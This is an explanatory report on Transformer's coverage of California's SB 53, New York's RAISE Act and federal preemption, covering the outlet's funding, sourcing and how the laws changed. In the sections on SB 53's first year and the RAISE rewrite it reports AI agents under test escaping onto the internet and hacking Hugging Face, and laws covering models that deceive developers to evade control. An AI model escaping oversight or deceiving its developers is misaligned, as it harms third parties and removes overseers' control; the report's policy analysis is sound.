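# Jasper Jackson and Transformer's coverage of US state AI safety laws and federal preemption

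## Who Jasper Jackson is and what Transformer does

Jasper Jackson is a London-based journalist and the managing editor of Transformer, an online publication and weekly newsletter about the power and politics of artificial intelligence. When he joined in September 2025, California's legislature was debating SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI systems. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which still needed the governor's signature. In Washington, opponents of such laws wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing them. Transformer covered all three debates, and Jackson's colleagues wrote much of the coverage.

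Jackson reported on the media before he covered AI. In January 2022, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, hired him as technology editor to run its Big Tech project. *Bureau of Investigative Journalism appoints Jackson its tech editor* (Ahmed, 2022) lists his earlier posts: assistant media editor at the Guardian; digital editor and then freelance media columnist at the New Statesman; special projects editor at First Draft; and journalist, editor and chief analyst at Briefing Media. He also has a master's degree in investigative journalism from City University of London.

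Transformer was much smaller than any of those places. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at the Economist, started it in May 2024 and produced it mostly alone for more than a year. The briefings of May and June 2025, which covered the first push in Congress against state AI laws and the passage of the RAISE Act in New York, carry only Hashim's byline. In September 2025 he relaunched the newsletter as a small newsroom. In the announcement, he introduced Jackson as managing editor; Celia Ford, formerly of Vox and Wired, as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area; and Jamie Condliffe as editor of a new opinion section. He also recommended Ford's first article, about the fight over SB 53.

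As managing editor, Jackson runs Transformer from day to day and edits the work of staff and freelancers. Hashim leads the newsroom and sets its strategy, while Condliffe commissions and edits outside opinion pieces. Late in 2025, Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter* advertised for a senior reporter who would report to Jackson and cover the White House, Congress, "key states" and the industry's lobbying. Transformer also said in the advertisement that its subscribers included senior officials in the US and British governments and leaders at every major AI company. That claim was part of a recruiting pitch, but it indicates whom the publication is trying to reach.

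### Who wrote what

Jackson can contribute to a Transformer piece by writing it, sharing the byline of a weekly briefing, or editing it. Transformer's list of articles shows the writers but not the editors, so readers can't tell from it which pieces he edited. He was often absent from the bylines around the turn of 2026. Hashim and Ford wrote the briefings of December 19 and January 9, and Hashim alone wrote an investigation of a Republican consultancy whose former staff were campaigning against AI laws. Jackson shared a byline with both of them on a set of predictions for 2026.

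Views are hardest to attribute in the weekly briefing, which opens with a long item called "The Big Story", followed by dozens of short entries on policy, companies and research. The longer items usually end with the writer's name, which is often the only way to tell whose views they express.

Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, published the week of the relaunch, is a good example of an issue in which a hasty reader could easily mistake Hashim's work for Jackson's. It is named for a Senate bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Hashim signed the analysis of the bill, while Jackson signed an item further down about British politics that doesn't discuss it. Jackson's item covers an AI infrastructure deal that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were expected to announce in Britain, the arrival of Liz Kendall as technology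 secretary, and the new AI minister under her, Kanishka Narayan, whom an unnamed "Welsh politics insider" called "sensible".

Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) share the byline of the August 28, 2026 briefing, *Think people hate AI now?*, but Jackson alone signed the lead item. In it he argued that public anger over data centers will look mild once AI starts to take people's jobs, and he called it "naive at best" to expect no serious effect on employment. Ford and the third writer, Veronica Irwin, may not share this opinion. The unsigned entries below the lead item belong to all three jointly.

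A signed item is best credited to its signer, an unsigned entry to the issue, and an article to the people in its byline. Jackson has some responsibility for the accuracy and fairness of what he edits, but that doesn't mean he shares his colleagues' conclusions. Hashim wrote at the relaunch that the staff "don't agree on everything".

### The outlook and the money

Transformer's editors hold that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, which they define as tools with unprecedented capabilities that would radically reshape society. They also think such technology could pose society-wide risks. They decline to give a probability or a date, and say only that the chance of such systems in the coming decades is large enough to take seriously. Beyond these shared views, they promise a range of opinions.

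That premise affects coverage of AI law. An editor who thinks a catastrophe is possible will treat a bill about catastrophic risk as important news, while a reader who thinks the danger is imaginary may find the choice of subject itself slanted. The hiring policy reinforces the premise, since the advertisement for a policy reporter asked for someone "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views". Many publications with a mission hire this way, but it means that staff who disagree will mostly still share basic assumptions.

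Transformer's publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also pays for reporters to work in other newsrooms. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation set up to manage the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and Transformer has used both names on its website.

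Tarbell depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists grants totaling almost $26 million from eleven funders between 2022 and 2026. The foundation supplied about $23.1 million of that, or 89%. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave another $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000. These sums went to Tarbell as a whole, not to Transformer alone. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell was pledging $10 million by the end of 2027 for coverage of AI in mainstream and independent outlets.

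Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) sets out rules meant to keep this money from influencing the journalism. Funders take no part in choosing stories and do not see or influence their content. When Transformer writes about a funder, or interviews someone who works for one, it must disclose the relationship. Transformer takes no advertising, sponsorship or payment for coverage. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, or funds that specialize in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. Friendships are exempt from disclosure, which is a real gap because AI policy is a small and sociable field.

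Transformer treats conversations as on the record unless the reporter and source agree otherwise beforehand. It grants anonymity for good reason, such as a source's fear of retaliation by an employer, but does not allow a public relations officer to appear as "a source familiar". It gives people and companies a chance to respond before it publishes criticism of them. Staff may use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, subject to the usual fact-checking.

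Transformer followed two of the rules in its issue on the SANDBOX Act. It corrected its earlier article on SB 53, which had put that bill further along in the legislature than it was. Hashim also quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who had attacked the SANDBOX Act, and disclosed in parentheses that Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, receives money from the institute. Hashim thought Kleinman was overstating the case but was "directionally correct". The disclosure also shows why Transformer's funding remains an issue, since one of Tarbell's donors was taking part in the dispute Hashim was assessing.

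### Criticism of the funding

The published criticism has focused on Tarbell's fellowships, which pay early-career reporters to work in other newsrooms. In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The groups mentioned in the fellow's story included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, and NBC added a disclosure.

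Tani, who is media editor of the news site Semafor, had doubts of his own. He granted that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, the AI company often associated with the safety camp. Still, he suggested that editors "may want to think twice" about taking in journalists paid by an organization with an ideological view of so large a story. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* went further. Its reviewers read the articles of the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the commonest subjects, often from angles popular with effective altruists. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger, and it has close ties to several of Tarbell's donors.)

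Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that a strict firewall separates the funding from the fellows' work and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He added that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. He told the Examiner that fellows and their host newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy". Naina Bajekal, director of communications at Coefficient Giving, said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions.

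The critics offer little evidence that donors dictate stories, and neither article gives an example of a funder changing one. The Examiner's review also doesn't compare the reporters Tarbell pays with other AI reporters, who were presumably writing about chatbots and self-harm in 2025 too. Tani's worry is harder to dismiss, because donors can affect coverage without interfering in any story, by choosing which journalism to fund.

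Neither article names Transformer, and the criticism applies to it only in part. A fellow at NBC answers to editors whom Tarbell does not employ, but Transformer has no such outside check. Tarbell publishes it, and Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sits on Tarbell's leadership team. OpenAI's complaint was mainly about a connection that NBC had not disclosed, whereas Transformer publishes its outlook and its main source of funding. Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic, which Tani mentions in passing, may be more awkward for coverage of AI law, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the week of the relaunch. None of this makes the coverage wrong, but it is a reason to check the reporting against statutes and official records where they exist.

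### Why the states moved first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used computing power as a stand-in. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations used in training. When Jackson joined Transformer, few federal regulations applied to the companies that build such models, as Hashim observed in the SANDBOX Act issue. Hashim also cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was unlikely to approve comprehensive AI legislation in 2025.

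Under the US Constitution, states can generally pass laws to protect their residents unless federal law preempts them. California had another reason to act, and more leverage, because several leading AI developers are headquartered there.

Congress can take that power back through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states demand more, while a "ceiling" forbids them to go beyond the federal rule. In this dispute, a moratorium is a fixed period during which states may not enforce their own AI laws. Supporters of state laws dislike it so much because it can take effect without any federal rules to replace the state ones. Its advocates answer that a company should not have to obey a "patchwork" of differing state laws all at once. The choice was still open in late 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin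 and Ford, 2026), a briefing published on November 20, reported on a bill in Congress that would create a federal floor and on new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside the labs.

California's first serious attempt had come in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, summarizes its requirements. Developers of frontier models would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol before training, and to build in the ability to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking their work. The bill would also have prohibited the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm,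 and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

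The disagreement was about what to do before good evidence exists. The committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that rules introduced too early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly. Newsom responded by convening a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then turned its recommendations into SB 53, a narrower bill based mainly on disclosure.

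## California's SB 53: the reporting and the law

Celia Ford wrote Transformer's main article on SB 53, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in the first week of September 2025, while the bill awaited a State Assembly vote. Hashim credited the article to her in the October 3 briefing, *OpenAI's descent into slop*. Jackson may have edited it, but no public record shows that he did, so its reporting and judgments are best treated as Ford's. The weekly briefing *SB 53 might actually pass* included a shorter, unsigned version.

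### What Ford reported

Ford traced the bill to the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out their principle of "trust but verify". Under this principle, the state should let companies design their own precautions, because they know most about their own systems, but should also make them disclose evidence and give outsiders ways to check it.

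Ford found it ironic that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had just rejected, apart from legal liability. That overstates the overlap, since SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous models and its shutdown requirement.

Ford reported that SB 53 would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. Most of these companies already did so, "albeit inconsistently", so she put more emphasis on the requirement that they follow their own frameworks. The state would also open a channel for reporting safety breaches, and whistleblower protection would cover contractors and other outside collaborators as well as employees.

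Legislators had just weakened the bill. They dropped the independent audits, due to start in 2030, that would have checked whether developers kept their promises, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Ford argued that without audits, the state would rarely catch violators unless someone inside a company spoke up. She saw one indirect benefit, since published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues an AI company.

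### The framing and the sources

Ford called SB 53 "watered-down" and wrote that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure" over SB 1047. The official record supports her description of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed it since the committee first approved it, and calls the result "very light-touch". Other local reporters agreed, including Winshell (2025), who wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

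"Buckled", however, is a claim about Newsom's motive, and Ford offered no evidence for it and left out the objection he made in his veto message. The bill's opponents were also more varied than the "ultrarich tech giants" of her opening paragraph. Eight of California's members of Congress had intervened against it, as Pho (2026) recalled in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

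Ford quoted Dean Ball the most. Ball had recently left a job as an AI adviser in the White House, and he was a good choice because he had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 and had no obvious reason to praise its successor. Ball doubted that SB 53 would ease the public's main worries about AI, but he said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". He has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

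Ford's use of Nathan Calvin is more open to criticism. She introduced him as a vice president of Encode, an "AI advocacy non-profit", and quoted his remark about the bill's opponents: "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy". According to the Assembly committee, Encode was one of the bill's three official sponsors. Ford didn't mention this, though readers needed to know it to judge the remark.

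Ford cited two other critics of the industry. One was the policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose post on X she used without noting that he used to work at OpenAI. The other was Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, whom she quoted from the Sacramento Bee as saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". She took OpenAI's position from a letter to the governor, and also cited a private post by an unnamed employee who was worried about the company's messaging. She did not quote an interview with any opponent of SB 53.

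### The industry's case

Ford gave the industry's new objections one sentence of about fifty words in an article of more than a thousand. Companies were complaining, mostly in private, that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The article then went straight to Calvin's dismissal of these objections, though all three deserve fuller discussion.

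The argument about paperwork relies on a fact in Ford's own article, that most large developers already publish safety documents. Legally obliging them to do so therefore requires staff time and lawyers' fees but adds little safety. It may even do harm, because companies that face penalties for breaking their promises have a reason to promise less, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what they must promise in their frameworks. The best reply is that companies can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, and that some had never adopted it.

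A useful account of safety tests can show competitors what a model does well and attackers where its defenses are weak. SB 53 lets developers redact such information. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Ford could have pointed out that this answers much of the objection about trade secrets. Allowing redactions also weakens the disclosure, because the company makes the first decision about what to withhold.

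OpenAI made the patchwork argument publicly, warning that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could slow innovation without making anyone safer (OpenAI, 2025). In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a passage that PYMNTS quoted, he wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The public gains little when a company that has satisfied one competent regulator must prove the same thing to several more, each with its own definitions and deadlines.

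Ford summarized this as a request for "a free pass", then cited Brundage's suspicion that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills. Her summary is fair only if the other regimes are weaker. The European code was weaker on one point because, as she noted, it did not require companies to publish their frameworks in full. The final bill makes a limited concession of the kind Lehane wanted by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. The bill also stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

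### From bill to law

Ball told Ford he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29. We can't judge from one correct forecast whether 75% was the right number, but the article's headline and expected timetable also proved accurate. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill faced more opposition then than in the Senate's earlier vote of 37 to 0, which came before Wiener added the transparency rules in July.

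Newsom's signing of the bill doesn't show whether Steyer was right about him and the industry's money, because legislators had already met many of the industry's objections. Newsom said in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were more guarded, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

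The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, and places heavier duties on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The committee's analysis of the final version gives these deadlines:

| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
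| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
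| Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The framework must address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

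Only the attorney general can seek penalties. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

Transformer made one lasting error about the law, which was to say that its whistleblower protections covered contractors. The final bill removed contractors and covered only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Ford may have been right about contractors when her article appeared, because legislators were still amending the bill that week. But Hashim repeated her description on October 3, when it was wrong because Newsom had already signed the final version. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) is about the late amendments. These limits matter more if, as Ford argued, enforcement depends on insiders.

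### The first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was over whether the model was autonomous enough to need them. OpenAI considered the wording of its framework ambiguous, and Calvin replied that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

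The dispute illustrates a weakness in the law, since a company that writes the rule binding it can use the rule's loose wording as a defense. The dispute also counts against Ford's prediction about whistleblowers, because Johnston's group built its case by comparing published documents with a product.

In a simpler case, SpaceXAI released its Grok 4.5 model on July 8, as Constellation Research reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Two days later, in a signed item in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Ford wrote that the company had published no safety information with the model and "may have broken the law". She credited the Midas Project with raising the issue. Forkast also found no model card, system card or safety benchmarks.

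Ford was right to write "may", because the duty applies only to frontier models and she did not show that SpaceXAI had used enough computing power on Grok 4.5 for it to qualify. It seems likely that it did, since the model was meant to compete with the best. Ford wrote that if this release "can't trigger enforcement, it's hard to imagine what would". No SB 53 case over the release was publicly known by early December.

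SpaceXAI was meanwhile fighting a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains the company's argument that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to disclose trade secrets and the First by compelling speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* treated the case as a threat to SB 53 and similar laws too. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be large. SB 53's redaction rule helps answer the trade-secret argument, but not the claim that the state may not compel the speech at all.

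In July, in the largest incident of the year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

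One of the late amendments limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. Ford did not mention it, and it may have come too late for her article. The amendment now looks at least as important as the loss of the audits. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

OpenAI's position had shifted by then. In July, Lehane (2026) praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. In August, the company asked California for stricter rules, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. That fits poorly with Brundage's theory that OpenAI only wanted fewer bills, although a company facing a state investigation has other reasons to sound cooperative.

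Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give his office details of all the incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

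Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the caption does not cite SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still rely on SB 53. It also resembles the indirect benefit Ford expected from the law, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

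The Carnegie study, published six days before the lawsuit, urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an anonymized annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change which developers the law covers.

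## New York's RAISE Act: the lobbying investigation and the rewritten law

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. The legislature did not send it to Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9. Between those dates, opponents pressed her to veto or weaken it, and Transformer tried to find out how much one of them was spending.

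The result was Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in early October 2025, the week after Newsom signed SB 53. Transformer's briefing that week, *We're all behind The Curve*, credits Marty Swant and Shakeel Hashim, not Jackson.

### Counting the money

The American Innovators Network is an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June, Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* that the group reportedly planned to invest "north of six figures" in fighting the RAISE Act and other AI bills in New York. By October, he and Swant had records to check that against, and they concluded that the network had put "at least $300,000" into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

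Most of the total came from state disclosure records, which listed more than $250,000 in contracts with lobbying firms. The rest came from Google and Facebook advertising records. The network had spent almost $60,000 since late June on Google ads, which were shown more than 6 million times. From the start of June to early August, it had spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, which were shown about 2 million times.

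These sums add up to at least $367,000, so the published figure was conservative. Swant and Hashim didn't explain the gap, but the lower figure reduced the risk of counting some money twice. A contract with one of the firms, J Strategies, included "grassroots mobilization" through social media and online petitions, so the firm could have bought some of the ads with its fee.

The records have other limits. A contract shows what a client agreed to pay, which may differ from what it paid, although a later Transformer article described the whole $300,000 as "spent". X publishes no figures for ad spending, so the total leaves out the network's ads there. The Google and Facebook figures count how many times the ads were shown, so they may count the same person more than once.

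The largest limitation is that some of the money concerned other bills. Swant and Hashim tied only the Google ads to the RAISE Act. They described the Facebook ads as a mixture and did not break down the lobbying contracts by bill. They could therefore show that just under $60,000, about a fifth of the headline figure, was aimed at the RAISE Act alone. Their phrase "AI regulation in the state" was accurate, but readers of an article about one bill could easily assume that all the money concerned that bill.

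### Who got to speak

Swant and Hashim interviewed the bill's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his bill on children's online safety two years before. Bores said he had shown the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December. Some had responded with "very substantive engagement", he said, but certain Californian venture capital groups had offered no edits and were now paying to kill the bill. He accused them of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

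That accusation seems to be aimed at Andreessen Horowitz, among others. The network did not answer multiple requests for comment, but Swant and Hashim don't mention asking the firm. They also don't say how much the bill's supporters had spent, which readers would need to know to judge Bores's claim that money had "drowned out" the debate.

The article presents opponents' views only through their letters and advertisements. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", and the network warned in ads on X that overregulation could wipe out thousands of tech jobs. The network declined to talk, so Transformer isn't to blame for leaving it out. But the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, another trade group, had both publicly called for a veto, and an interview with either would have helped. Instead, Transformer published an op-ed by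 Bores the same week and linked to it from the article. Swant and Hashim also cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill, without naming the pollster or giving the wording of the question.

They did quote one outside expert, Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who said much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable". This was close to the strongest argument against the bill, but it appeared in only one sentence at the end of the article.

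### The case against the bill

The October article left out Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also criticized the bill. His criticism was harder to dismiss than the trade groups' because Anthropic usually sides with advocates of AI safety. In June, Transformer had reported his concerns that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies".

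The text of the bill partly supports his complaint about definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The bill did not specify how likely such harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable, and there is no accepted way to calculate the odds. A developer that misjudged them could be fined $10 million.

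The incident-reporting rule raised a similar problem. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. AI agents often do things nobody asked for, and a company would have had 72 hours to decide which of these gave such evidence.

Supporters can reply that courts apply reasonableness standards to many other industries, and that precise technical requirements would soon be out of date. Bores himself argued that voluntary promises had failed. He said the companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 but were still releasing models without publishing safety information.

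Clark's worry about smaller companies is less convincing. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and an essay on the bill, *rtfb the raise act*, points out that these "smaller" companies were a handful of large ones. Still, a $10 million fine would hurt a young company that relies on investors' money far more than it would hurt Google.

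The trade groups made cruder objections. The Software and Information Industry Association had asked lawmakers to withdraw the bill, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Chamber of Progress called it an "eviction notice" for AI startups, which is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold. It also said that legislators had rushed the bill. Hashim thought this seemed false, since Transformer had been covering the bill since January. But according to Plural Policy, the legislature printed the final version on June 9 and passed it three days later, so opponents had little time to study it.

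### Hochul's rewrite

Swant and Hashim reported in October that insiders expected Hochul to sign the bill but feared she would weaken it first. In New York, the governor and legislature can agree on changes when she signs a bill and enact them afterwards through a chapter amendment.

On December 11, Transformer published *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an exclusive by the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky. Lapowsky reported that Hochul wanted to replace the whole bill with text copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. She relied on two anonymous sources who had read the governor's edits. Both clearly disliked the proposal. One complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become a ceiling, and one saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. Lapowsky did not say whether they worked for the bill's supporters.

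She sought comment from Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, who would not discuss the details, and from Tech:NYC, the local industry group, which declined. The sources claimed Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's.

Lapowsky's evidence about Hochul's motives was weaker. That week Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The ad described the RAISE Act as part of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Lapowsky suggested that the ad, which came many months before the primary, might have been timed to influence Hochul. One source's "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her, but that is not evidence. Lapowsky also reported that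 Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser, which if anything gave her a reason to please him. Devoe said that donations have no effect on the governor's decisions.

When Hochul signed the bill on December 19, she justified changing it by writing that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final law. Clark had made a similar complaint in June. But vague definitions don't explain why Hochul also wanted to cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%.

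Hashim and Ford's December 12 briefing had the phrase "Hochul guts the RAISE Act" in its subtitle, while she and the legislature could still negotiate. One of Lapowsky's sources had also thought the offer was "take it or leave it". The legislature eventually won some changes. It passed the chapter amendment in March 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

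| | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | More than $100 million in computing costs for training frontier models | Frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as the proposal; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
| Release ban | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
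| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only show an increased risk | Only after harm had occurred, according to Lapowsky, who gave no deadline | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

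Lapowsky's central claim held up well. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original text and replaces it with provisions that closely follow SB 53. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and sets fines for repeat violations at three times what Hochul had proposed.

Unlike California, New York also created a dedicated office, housed inside its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their main owners and pay a share of its costs. DWT points out that the department can write regulations to carry out the law, a broad power that SB 53 does not give to its counterpart in California. The importance of this power will depend on the regulations, but it makes "copycat", Lapowsky's headline word, an incomplete description of the final law.

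The narrower definition of an incident, nearly identical to SB 53's, was a real loss for the bill's supporters. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below California's threshold for a report, but the bill the legislature first passed would probably have required one, because the agents acted on their own in a way that suggested greater danger. But Lapowsky slightly overstated the change, because the final law, like SB 53, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before anyone is harmed.

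### A developer with no revenue

Swant and Hashim, like Lapowsky, stressed that the original bill would reach companies that train powerful models before earning much money. Swant and Hashim cited Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. The bill's definitions make this less certain than either article suggested.

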